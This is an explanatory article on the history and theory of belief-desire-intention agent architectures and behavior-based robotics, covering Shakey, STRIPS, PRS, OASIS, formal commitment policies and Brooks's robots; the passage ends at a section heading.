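# Belief-Desire-Intention Architectures and Behavior-Based Robotics: Does Purpose Need a Stored Goal?

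## The question and the robots that raised it

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures and behavior-based robotics are two approaches to building machines that act on their own in changing surroundings. Both took shape in the mid-1980s as reactions to earlier robots that planned carefully and moved very slowly. A BDI agent is a program organized around explicit records of its beliefs (its information), desires (its objectives) and intentions (the courses of action it has adopted). A behavior-based robot has no such central record. Its designers divide its control into parallel activities that each link sensing directly to action, and the robot's overall conduct comes from how those activities combine. The best-known behavior-based robots came from Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

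The two schools disagree about whether a machine that reliably gets something done must have something inside it that represents what it is trying to do. The answer affects what an engineer builds. A user can inspect and replace a stored goal, but a machine that has one also needs parts that compare the goal with the world and choose actions based on the difference. Each part takes time to run and can go wrong. The question has since come up again with language-model agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools and usually receive their objective as text.

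### Thermostats, float valves and torpedoes

Some of the disagreement is about words, so this section defines three terms. *Purposive competence* means reliably bringing about a certain kind of outcome across varied starting points and disturbances. An observer can establish it without examining the machine's internals. A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and that the machine uses to choose or correct its actions. An *implicit purpose* is an outcome that designers built a machine to bring about, even though no internal state stands for it.

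A household thermostat has a simple represented goal. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, uses it as an example of a simple agent: its sensor gives one of two signals, too cold or all right, and two rules turn the heating on or off. The heating may not warm the room, since someone may have left the door open, but the thermostat keeps checking. The goal is represented because the dial's position stands for a temperature. If someone moves the dial from 18 degrees to 21, the same sensor, rules and heater will now hold the room at 21. *Retargeting* means giving a machine a new goal by changing one internal state and leaving the rest of its control as it was.

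The float valve in a toilet cistern has only an implicit purpose. When the water falls, a float sinks and its arm opens the valve, which shuts again once the rising water has lifted the float. The cistern refills to the same level after every flush, whether the mains pressure is high or low, so the valve serves its purpose as well as the thermostat does. But no part of it represents that level. The length of the arm and the height of the valve determine where the water stops, so changing the level requires altering the linkage that opens and shuts the valve.

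The contrast is less clear than it looks. Some float valves have an adjusting screw, and a thermostat with a threshold permanently set at the factory would still follow Wooldridge's two rules. Adding the screw or fixing the threshold would change only whether the device has a separate state that a user can reset, not how well it performs. Much of the dispute between the two schools is about how much that difference matters.

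The first influential account of purpose in machines defined it by behavior, without requiring a stored goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to classify behavior by an object's inputs and outputs alone, ignoring its internal organization. They counted behavior as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to some final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this test, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no end state. They distinguished purposeful behavior that uses negative feedback, in which the remaining error continually corrects the movement, and noted that badly damped feedback makes a machine overshoot in ever wider swings. The essay grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict an aircraft's position for anti-aircraft guns, and Pickering,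 in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, treats it as central to the founding of cybernetics. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol in the same spirit. With two vacuum tubes, a photocell and a touch contact, a tortoise steered towards moderate light and backed away from obstacles. When its battery ran low, it made for a lit hutch where it could recharge, although nothing in its circuit represented a full battery. The 1943 test treats the thermostat, the float valve and the tortoise alike because it considers only behavior, so it can establish purposive competence but not whether a machine represents its goals.

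### Shakey and the sense-model-plan-act design

Artificial intelligence researchers in the 1960s put the goal inside the machine, along with a description of the world. Their landmark robot was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the project's founder wanted a test bed that would join reasoning, planning, vision and language understanding in one system. The vehicle was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and a large computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, reprints the ground rules of 1966. One rule was that the robot's environment should be extensive, which the team said forced them at once to look for efficient internal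 representations of the world.

The resulting design later became known as *sense-model-plan-act*. Programs turn sensor readings into a world model, a planner takes the model and a goal and searches for a sequence of actions, and an executor carries out the sequence. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes the Stanford Cart and the French robot Hilare in the same terms as Shakey. He thought the most important feature of the design was that once the model existed, the planner could ignore the actual world and work on the model alone.

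Shakey's model was a list of sentences in formal logic, 170 of them at the start of one set of experiments. The goal was another such sentence. The planner, STRIPS, looked for a series of actions that would turn the model into one from which the goal followed. For each action, it needed a precondition, a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explain why the lists are so short. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to supply an axiom for every relation an action left alone, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot moves. STRIPS names only the relations an action changes and assumes all the others persist.

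A small example from Nilsson's collection shows the whole process. The robot is in room R1. A box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with a third room, R3. The goal is that some box be in R1:

∃x (BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1))

Two actions are available, here with *d* for a door, *b* for a box, and *p* and *q* for rooms.

| Action | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
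| GOTHRU(d, p, q) | Robot in p; d connects p and q | Robot's old location | Robot in q |
| PUSHTHRU(b, d, p, q) | Robot and b in p; d connects p and q | Old locations of robot and b | Robot and b in q |

STRIPS first attempts to prove the goal from the model as it stands. The proof fails, but it could go through if the model contained the sentence INROOM(BOX1, R1). PUSHTHRU can add that sentence, so its precondition becomes a subgoal: the robot must be in the same room as the box, with a door from there to R1. This proof fails as well, because the robot is in R1 and the box in R2. GOTHRU can supply the missing sentence, and its own precondition already holds. STRIPS therefore applies GOTHRU to the model, which yields a second model with the robot in R2, then applies PUSHTHRU to that, and from the third model it can prove the goal. The finished plan is

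GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

The robot has not moved yet. The goal sentence fully qualifies as a represented goal, and changing the goal is easy. If R3 replaces R1 in that sentence, the same search through the same two actions produces a plan for pushing the box the other way.

### When the box moves

Suppose someone pushes the box through D2 into R3 while the search is running. The plan is still logically correct, because every proof behind it refers to the model, and the model still has the box in R2. The robot drives through D1 and finds R2 empty. An executor that only carried out the listed actions in order would go through the pushing motion without a box and then, following the add list, record the box as being in R1. The model would then satisfy the goal even though the box was in R3, two rooms away.

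The trouble comes from the assumption that unnamed relations persist. It works for the robot's own actions, whose effects the programmer has listed, but fails as soon as anybody else acts. Wooldridge finds the same assumption in ordinary computer procedures, which rely on the environment staying the same while they run. He adds that they also rely on the goal remaining worth achieving. This can fail too, because if a colleague carries another box into R1 during the search, the goal is already met and the errand is pointless.

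How often this happens depends on how long the robot takes. Brooks reports in *New Approaches to Robotics* that one pass through the sense-model-plan-act cycle could often take one to five minutes or more. If relevant changes occur at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and a cycle lasts T minutes, the chance that nothing relevant has changed by the time the robot acts is e^(−λT). With one change every ten minutes and a five-minute cycle, that is about 61 percent. With one change a minute, it is below 1 percent, and planning again does not help because the new plan is just as likely to be out of date. At the same rate of change, a one-second cycle would give 98 percent. A faster planner alone would not have shortened the cycle enough, since by Brooks's account perception and model-building used most of the computing time on these robots.

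Shakey could recover from errors better than the bare design suggests. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the approach as a one-way flow from sensors to model to plan to motors, which fits the textbook version more closely than the robot. Shakey's executor, PLANEX, kept a table of the conditions on which each remaining part of the plan depended. After every action, it searched for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps could still reach the goal, and resumed there. It could repeat a failed step or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance, and if no part of the plan applied any longer, it returned the problem to STRIPS. In one experiment, the team placed a box that was not in the model in front of a door on Shakey's route. The camera detected the box, the program entered it as BOX3, and PLANEX found a way round through another room using the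 same general plan. Looking back, Kuipers and colleagues call this ability to detect and repair errors a critically important part of the software.

PLANEX checked its conditions against the model, however, so it could respond to a change only after a sensing routine had recorded it. According to Nilsson's collection, the surprise box stood in the one room whose contents the model listed as unknown, so the program took a picture before crossing. If the robot bumped into something in a known room, the vision routine re-estimated the robot's position. It looked for a new object only in an unknown room. The robot would therefore at first have treated a box that somebody had moved into a known room as a navigation error.

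The test conditions were gentle. According to Brooks, a "gremlin" sometimes secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and slowly moving shadows were enough to make the Stanford Cart fail. Shakey's rooms were bare and evenly lit, with dark baseboards and painted blocks to suit the camera. Even so, Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that making and carrying out a plan took hours, on a very good day. Brooks, the project's sharpest critic, still conceded in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched all of Shakey's performance in a more general setting such as an office. But the builders of such robots had expected to solve the static case first and then extend the solution to a changing world, and none of the early systems reached the second stage.

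### Two responses

According to Brooks, several groups began rethinking the design around 1984, more or less independently. They wanted robots that could work at the speed of animals and people, with unreliable sensors, in places where other things were happening.

One response was to keep the stored goal and manage the machine's commitment to it. A machine that deliberates slowly cannot replan at every change, but it cannot ignore changes either. Wooldridge describes how an agent may keep executing a procedure that no longer serves a purpose, or react so constantly that it never pursues a goal long enough to achieve it. To avoid both failures, a BDI agent treats a course of action it has adopted as an intention, which it keeps until a stated condition releases it. Designers also limit *reconsideration*, in which the agent stops to check whether to keep an intention, and supply a *plan library*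 of prewritten procedures so that the agent need not search for a plan from scratch. The philosopher Michael Bratman provided much of the underlying theory.

Brooks and others chose to remove the central store. A robot that doesn't store which room the box is in can't have outdated information about it. Gat reports the movement's slogan, that the world is its own best model, but also notes a drawback, which is that a robot relying on its sensors from moment to moment can lose track of a wall because one sonar echo bounced the wrong way.

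In the box example, though, the error was in the outdated belief about where the box was, not in the goal sentence. The case for dropping represented goals therefore needs a further step. A plausible one is that a goal sentence is useless without a model to test it against, so a designer who gives up the model has little reason to keep the goal. Over the following decade, researchers disagreed about whether this is right or whether a machine can keep a goal while giving up most of the model. Several of the designs below belong to neither camp.

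| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | SRI reissues the Shakey reports; several groups start to rethink robot control |
| 1986 | Brooks publishes the subsumption architecture, a layered design in which higher layers can override lower ones that keep running; Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling publish work on compiling a formal specification into circuits that manipulate no symbols |
| 1987 | Bratman publishes *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*; Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky describe the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program; Philip Agre and David Chapman present Pengi, which plays a video game without planning; Marcel Schoppers proposes "universal plans" that fix an action in advance for every situation |
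| 1989 | James Firby's thesis gives the earliest description of an architecture with separate layers for planning, sequencing and reactive control |
| 1991 | Brooks sets out the behavior-based position in full, and David Kirsh publishes a critique; Anand Rao and Georgeff give BDI agents a formal logic; three groups report three-layer robots |
| 1995 | Rao and Georgeff publish *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice*, which joins the logic to working systems |

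## The case for stored intentions: belief-desire-intention agents

The central idea of BDI agents comes from an argument in the philosophy of action about what an intention is. Rao and Georgeff observed in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) that most philosophical theories had reduced intentions to beliefs and desires. On such a view, intending to go to the library today is just wanting to go and believing that you will. Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this view leaves something out, and he treated intentions as parts of plans, usually incomplete ones, that people make in advance and then reason from.

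### Why a desire is not enough

A desire does not settle what a person will do. The woman can rationally want to spend the afternoon at the library and also want to spend it at home, but she cannot rationally intend both. Forming an intention settles where she will go, and she has to do that before it makes sense to work out which bus to take.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a proposal for building machines whose existing plans would reduce the reasoning they still had to do. They allowed that an agent with unlimited computing power might work out at every instant which action had the highest expected value, but real agents take time to compute, and the world may change meanwhile, as it could while Shakey was planning.

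Plans do this partly by posing specific problems about means. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to work out how to get it, by borrowing or buying it, and can ignore everything else she might do with the day. She doesn't have to solve the problem at once, but she must solve it before it is too late to carry out the plan.

Plans also screen out options. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, so an agent that has adopted one of these plans can discard the other without weighing its merits. The lunch does not conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, since the agent could use a credit card. Every added detail rules something out, which is one reason to leave plans incomplete. Another is that the agent can't foresee much of what will happen, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. STRIPS, by contrast,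 worked out every step before the robot moved.

Finally, intentions support coordination. An agent that intends to be at a meeting can assume it will be there when it plans the rest of its day, and colleagues who know of the intention can assume this too when they make their own plans.

Even a strong desire would not do all this, though a defender of the older view might reply that it would. A desire competes with other desires every time the agent chooses, so any new attraction makes the agent reconsider. The agent saves time only if it treats the choice as settled. Bratman thought intentions irreducible in this sense, which gives an engineer a reason to include a state that persists after the choice and that the agent does not recompute at every moment.

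### When to reopen a decision

An agent should sometimes change its plans, and the 1988 design is meant to control when it does. New options come from reasoning about means or from changes in the surroundings. A *compatibility filter* compares them with the agent's plans and removes those that conflict. This check must take much less computation than full deliberation, or it would save nothing. One suggestion is to test only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a simple filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts or block one that doesn't.

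A *filter override* runs alongside the filter and sets the conditions under which the agent deliberates about a conflicting option anyway. The agent is called cautious when such an option triggers the override and bold when it does not.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal's display, assumes the picture tube has burned out, and takes a new tube along. On arrival it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because turning a knob is far easier than replacing a tube. In a second case, the old tube is repairable. Rosie makes a complicated comparison of repair and replacement and correctly decides that repair is slightly better. The gain is too small to justify the comparison, so Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to the next job. In a third case, Rosie finds a spare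 tube of another kind in the room and ignores it. Even if the spare is slightly better, this boldness is worthwhile if comparing the two would have kept Rosie from more important work.

No override can get every case right. To reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would in effect need to know the answer already, and Bratman and colleagues remark that its designer might as well make it switch immediately. In practice, the designer trades one kind of error for another. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing one, and will then waste some time deliberating about old tubes that it should replace anyway. In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman conjectured that designers of such planners might judge reconsideration policies purely by their consequences, but he defended a more restricted approach for human planners.

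### Rao and Georgeff's dilemma

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, made the same case from an engineering problem. Their example in *BDI Agents* is a program that puts aircraft in order as they approach an airport. The program gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it needs a lasting record of its surroundings (its beliefs). It also needs information about its objectives and their priorities (its desires).

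The argument for intentions starts from the fact that the wind can change while the program computes a landing order, and again while the aircraft are following it. A program based on decision theory would choose again after each change, while a conventional program would carry on to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff reject both approaches because choosing again takes time, during which more may change, and carrying on risks completing a course of action that no longer achieves anything.

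Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes two minutes to choose a course of action with five one-minute steps, and that relevant changes occur at random about once every ten minutes. If the agent chooses before every step, it needs fifteen minutes for five minutes of action, and there is still a 26 percent chance that something relevant changes between the start of each choice and the end of the step that follows. If it chooses only once, it finishes in seven minutes, but there is about a 50 percent chance that something relevant changes in that time. It would do better to choose once and choose again only after a relevant change.

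To continue with the course of action it chose last, the agent has to store it. Rao and Georgeff call this stored course the agent's intentions. They also assume that the agent can recognize a potentially significant change instantaneously. This matters because if checking whether a gust affects the landing order takes as long as computing a new order, the agent saves no time by checking first.

Rao and Georgeff concede that a system may generate its objectives functionally, without storing them. An air-traffic program could, for instance, derive the aim of landing each aircraft from the aircraft currently on the radar. The dilemma therefore supports storing the chosen course of action but leaves open whether a machine must store a goal. In practice, storing a course of action often involves storing goals, because a plan usually includes outcomes to achieve along the way. But a stored list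 of movements without any represented goal would also satisfy the argument.

Georgeff later took a stronger position. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel paper by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, he includes goals among the things that a system in a changing world must store, because it needs them to recover from failure. Conventional software runs a routine with no record of its purpose, so it can recover only in ways that a programmer has written out beforehand. A traveler who misses a train can find another route because she remembers where she was going, which she could not work out by looking around the station. The argument is weaker for the aircraft, since any that have not landed will still be on the radar after a failure.

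Rao and Georgeff also concede that engineers can specify a system in BDI terms without giving it separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They prefer to include these structures for practical reasons. They find the structures useful when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and expect them to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. So we cannot infer that a machine stores intentions just because a BDI description fits it.

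### The interpreter loop

The architecture they propose does have the matching structures, along with a queue of events. An event may come from outside, like a sensor reading, or from inside, like a new subgoal. After setting up its initial state, the program repeats seven steps.

| Line of the loop | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `option-generator` | Reads the event queue and lists possible responses |
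| `deliberate` | Selects which of these options to adopt |
| `update-intentions` | Adds the selected options to the stored intentions |
| `execute` | Performs a single indivisible action, if an intention calls for one now |
| `get-new-external-events` | Adds to the queue whatever has happened outside during the cycle |
| `drop-successful-attitudes` | Deletes desires that the agent has achieved and intentions that it has fulfilled |
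| `drop-impossible-attitudes` | Deletes desires that the agent cannot achieve and intentions that it cannot carry out |

An intention stays in the store until it is finished or impossible, so the agent doesn't have to justify it again each cycle. Because the program performs at most one small action before it collects new events, it can also respond to a change partway through a plan.

Rao and Georgeff describe this version as an idealization. Its beliefs, desires and intentions include all their own logical consequences, and the proof procedures it would need are not computable. An ordinary theorem prover would not solve the problem, because there is no limit on how long it might take and the agent has to act in the meantime.

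### The Procedural Reasoning System

Their practical version simplifies the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky had developed at SRI, the institute that built Shakey. It keeps the loop but restricts what the stores may contain.

A PRS agent's beliefs are facts about the current state of the world, stated without variables or the connectives "or" and "if". The program can record that valve 1 is closed, but not that either valve 1 or valve 2 is closed. The agent believes something only in the sense that the corresponding sentence is in its database.

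Each plan in the plan library has an *invocation condition*, which specifies the event that triggers the plan, a *precondition*, which must be true for the agent to use it, and a *body* of actions and subgoals. PRS looks for a plan whose conditions are met, whereas STRIPS searched for a proof.

An intention is a stack of plans, like the stack of unfinished subroutines in an ordinary program. When the agent reaches a subgoal in the body of a plan, it finds a plan for the subgoal and puts it on top. When the top plan is finished, the agent removes it and resumes the one below. Wooldridge notes that the more abstract intentions tend to be near the bottom. An agent may have several stacks at once, some active and some suspended.

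In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) tested PRS on Flakey, SRI's new mobile robot, in the role of an astronaut's assistant. In their scenario, the robot is going to fetch a wrench when it detects a warning light for one of the space station's jets. It interrupts the errand, diagnoses and corrects the fault, and resumes the errand. Flakey carried out much of this in SRI's hallways, while a person at a keyboard simulated the malfunction. Its route plans were deliberately sketchy, such as going to the end of the corridor, turning right and finding the third room on the left. Other plans filled in the details as it went.

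A second application shows why an agent might need several intentions at a time. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand used PRS to handle faults in a simulation of the space shuttle's thruster system. When an astronaut moves a switch to close a valve, the valve takes about two seconds to respond. Until it does, the indicator doesn't match the switch, and it briefly shows a striped pattern that can also mean a fault. PRS then has one intention to confirm that the valve has closed, another to check the mismatch and a third to check the stripes. It suspends both checks. The check on the stripes resumes when the switch and indicator match or after ten seconds, and then either disappears or leads to a warning. A program that responded only to current readings would raise a false alarm every time somebody moved a switch. To avoid this,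 the program needs some memory of what it is waiting for, though in this case a simple timer might be enough.

### Collecting cans

A small invented example shows how the parts work together. A user tells an office robot to collect empty cans. Its database says that it is in the hall, that can1 is in office1 and can2 in office2, and that both doors are open:

AT(hall), IN(can1, office1), IN(can2, office2), OPEN(office1), OPEN(office2)

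The instruction adds a goal, CANS, which means that the offices are free of empty cans. The library has two plans, where *c* is any can and *r* is any room.

| Plan | Invocation condition | Precondition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETCH(c, r) | CANS is new, or still unmet after a plan ends | IN(c, r) | Achieve AT(r); look for c; put c in the basket |
| GO(r) | AT(r) is a new subgoal | OPEN(r) | Drive to r |

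While the robot is on its way to office1, somebody throws can1 away. For simplicity, each drive takes one cycle.

| Cycle | Event | Intention stack, top plan first | Action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal CANS | FETCH(can1, office1) | Posts the subgoal AT(office1) | No change to the stack |
| 2 | New subgoal AT(office1) | GO(office1); FETCH(can1, office1) | Drives to office1 | AT(office1) replaces AT(hall); GO has succeeded and comes off the stack |
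| 3 | Arrival in office1 | FETCH(can1, office1) | Looks for can1 | The camera finds no can; the program deletes IN(can1, office1) and drops FETCH as impossible |
| 4 | CANS still unmet | FETCH(can2, office2) | Posts the subgoal AT(office2) | No change to the stack |
| 5 | New subgoal AT(office2) | GO(office2); FETCH(can2, office2) | Drives to office2 | AT(office2) replaces AT(office1); GO comes off the stack |

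In cycle 1 both cans were options, and the program chose can1. It did not compare them again in cycle 2, although a strict decision theorist would have required it to. Two more cycles will put can2 in the basket. The robot makes a wasted trip because of the missing can, but it does not have to replan, since in cycle 4 the program only has to look up another plan that fits.

The robot could recover in cycle 4 without the stored goal that appears to explain the recovery. A designer could leave CANS out and have the program propose FETCH whenever its database lists a can in an office. The robot would then go through the same five cycles, with its objective generated functionally, as Rao and Georgeff allow. Storing CANS would make a difference when the user wanted something else, because she could cancel the job by deleting one item, instead of somebody having to change the rule that proposes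 FETCH or add another condition to it.

This robot is easy to retarget only to goals that its plan library covers. If the subgoal AT(office2) becomes AT(kitchen), the same GO plan will take the robot to the kitchen, provided that the door is open. If the user replaces CANS with a goal about watering plants, the robot will do nothing, because no plan in the library mentions plants. STRIPS, by contrast, could search for a way to reach any goal that its actions could bring about. Georgeff and Lansky agreed that a robot should also be able to form plans from first principles, but they thought this was too slow to rely on when the robot must replan often.

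### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

The robot gave up on can1 when it could no longer see how to get it. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper defines this policy and two alternatives in a logic in which the future branches. Let φ be the statement that can1 is in the basket, and let ◇φ mean that φ is true sooner or later. A statement is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch and *optional* if it holds on at least one. INTEND, GOAL and BEL mark what the agent intends, has as a goal and believes. Each policy then has the form

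INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) until R ]

where R is the condition that releases the agent from its intention.

| Commitment | Release condition R | The robot may give up on can1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It believes that can1 is in the basket |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) | It believes this, or no longer believes that it can get can1 there |
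| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It believes this, or no longer has getting can1 there as a goal |

The interpreter loop produces roughly single-minded commitment to each plan. Without the loop's last line, the robot would keep trying to fetch a can that no longer exists. An open-minded robot would stop if can1 had vanished, because in this logic an agent cannot have a goal it does not believe is achievable. It would also stop if the user canceled the job while can1 was still on the desk.

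Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop its intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so it will eventually believe this, even if can1 is at the dump. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they acknowledge that real agents often cannot meet that standard. They don't recommend one policy for all purposes. One mixture that interests them is an agent open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

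Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had published an influential alternative in 1990. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate formally. Let C mean that the agent has chosen that φ should become true later. In the notation used above, the agent then has φ as a persistent goal if

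C and BEL(not φ) and [ C until ( BEL(φ) or BEL(not ◇φ) ) ]

In words, the agent has chosen that φ should become true later, believes that it isn't true yet, and will keep that choice at least until it believes either that φ is true or that it never will be. This is slightly stricter than single-minded commitment. If a robot finds office1 empty and doesn't know whether can1 still exists, it may give up under Rao and Georgeff's definition because it no longer believes that it can succeed, whereas under Cohen and Levesque's it must first believe that it can't succeed.

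In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to. This excludes accidents, such as knocking a can into the basket while turning round. Unlike Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of beliefs and goals. But the definition requires a pattern of beliefs and goals over time, so an agent that satisfies it must still retain something from one moment to the next. Most of Bratman's point therefore still holds for someone designing a machine.

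Munindar Singh found several faults in the theory. One is that an agent that has just performed an action cannot intend to perform the same type of action again straight away, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that it has not yet reached the goal. A can-collecting robot, for example, could not intentionally drop two cans into its basket in a row. Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each action to an expected outcome, so that the second drop aims to get a different can into the basket. Singh also objected that the theory allows an agent's goals to come true without the agent doing anything about them. Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever.

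### Air traffic at Sydney

The most ambitious application that Rao and Georgeff describe is OASIS, a system to help controllers manage the flow of aircraft into Sydney airport. Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (1991) reported that the institute was developing a system for Sydney's controllers to reduce delays and their cost. According to *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a promotional description, the system compares each aircraft's progress with the planned sequence, notifies the controller of significant differences and suggests corrections.

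OASIS had one agent for each arriving aircraft, plus a few that served the whole system, including a sequencer, a wind modeler and a trajectory checker. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. An aircraft agent's desires were the flight paths that would bring its aircraft in at the assigned time, and its intentions were the best of these paths, judged by fuel consumption, aircraft performance and other criteria. In the implemented version, the plan library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agent never considered flying low at full speed, even when that would have met the assigned time.

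The sequencer was single-minded, meaning that once it had chosen a landing order, it kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff contrast this with classical decision theory, which would require recalculating the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still arrive on time.

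When Rao and Georgeff wrote in 1995, OASIS was in trials at Sydney, running on live radar data in parallel with normal operations. The trials are evidence that a program with explicit intentions could keep up with real air traffic, a much larger problem than Flakey's errands. But they give no figures for delays and no comparison with another kind of system, so the trials cannot show that stored intentions made the sequencing better.

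The one measured improvement in their paper comes from a different project, a simulation of air combat. The original program represented pilots' reasoning as rules in FORTRAN. After the developers replaced the rules with BDI plans, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months. Rao and Georgeff attribute this to a high-level language that let users write down their knowledge directly, without mastering low-level programming. They also say that users can add a plan without modifying existing ones, because the system calls up plans by situation or purpose. The figure supports their claim that explicit structures make a system easier to maintain. It doesn't measure whether the simulated pilots flew better, and a good rule language without intentions might have saved much of the same time.

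A PRS application could succeed without supporting Bratman's claim that intentions focus reasoning. In the panel paper, Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on the 1988 design, distinguishes that claim from PRS, which is a programming environment. The designer of a PRS application decides how its beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another, and can ignore Bratman's claim altogether. A direct test would have to compare agents that differ only in how readily they reconsider their intentions, as David Kinny and Georgeff did in 1991 in a simulated world called Tileworld.

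## The case against a central goal: behavior-based robots

While SRI was giving its robot Flakey a stack of intentions, Rodney Brooks was building robots at MIT that had no such structure. In 1987 he argued that a robot needs no process, central or distributed, that selects among explicitly represented goals to decide what to do next. Each layer of the robot's control may still have its own purpose, such as avoiding obstacles, because a designer built it to do that. People who watch the robot may see a single coherent purpose, but in Brooks's view that purpose is their description of how the layers behave together.

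Brooks therefore accepted that robots could have implicit purposes but denied that they needed represented goals. Critics often took him to be rejecting all internal representation. Jordanous's historical review *Intelligence without Representation* (2020) quotes his reply, in which he rejects "explicit representations of goals within the machine" but accepts partial models of the world. A robot can hold some information about its surroundings and still fit his claim. Researchers have since disputed whether his own robots lacked goals.

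Squirt, the smallest robot Brooks's group built, had a purpose that only an observer would describe. It weighed about 50 grams and had two layers of control (Brooks, 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*). The lower layer moved it in a spiral until its light sensor read dark, then stopped it. The upper layer used two microphones to find the direction of sounds. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it overrode the lower layer and drove Squirt straight towards where the noise had come from. When that drive timed out, the lower layer looked for a new dark spot. Over time Squirt moved towards wherever most was going on. An observer might well say that it liked to hide near the action, although its 1,300-byte program dealt only with light, noise and time.

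A single robot that reliably does a job without a represented goal would prove that the job doesn't require one, even though robots with represented goals might do it just as well. Brooks also believed that his way of building robots was better, and he needed engineering reasons to support that.

### Sensing the world instead of storing it

Brooks argued against the *symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence works by operating on symbols, as Shakey's planner did. He objected that no single description of the world suits every task. In a standard puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas. Programmers described its world in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what, which doesn't help in deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

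His alternative was the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which says that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. In his group's experience, engineers who accepted this soon found they didn't need traditional symbols. This led to the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the engineer's problem is to sense the right things often enough.

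The clocks on most of the MIT robots ticked every 0.04 seconds. The robots took longer than one tick to respond, because a signal might have to pass through several stages and some sensors were slow. The laser range finder on one robot, Herbert, produced one image per second. But the world still had far less time to change during a one-second delay than during the minutes that a sense-model-plan-act cycle could take.

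This is a strong argument against storing information that a robot can easily sense, but a weaker one against storing goals. A robot can see where the empty cans in an office are, but not that somebody wants them removed. The designer has to build that into the machine somehow. Brooks put it into the connections between sensors and motors, and he wrote that a physically grounded system eventually has to express all its goals and desires as physical action. An engineer could instead have the robot sense continually and also store one sentence about its purpose. The objection to storing that sentence would have to be that the robot needs extra parts to act on it.

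Brooks also appealed to evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of evolutionary time therefore went into developing the ability to move about and sense a changing environment. He inferred that this ability was the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once it is in place. He said that mobile robots built on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones, in reply to the argument that progress sped up because symbols had emerged and that engineers could therefore skip the early stages and start with symbols.

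That answer makes the argument depend on the robots. The dates alone are weak evidence, because the time a trait took to evolve depends on what natural selection favored as well as on how difficult the trait was. The dates also bear more on which abilities engineers should build first than on whether a robot needs a stored goal.

### Wires, registers and timers

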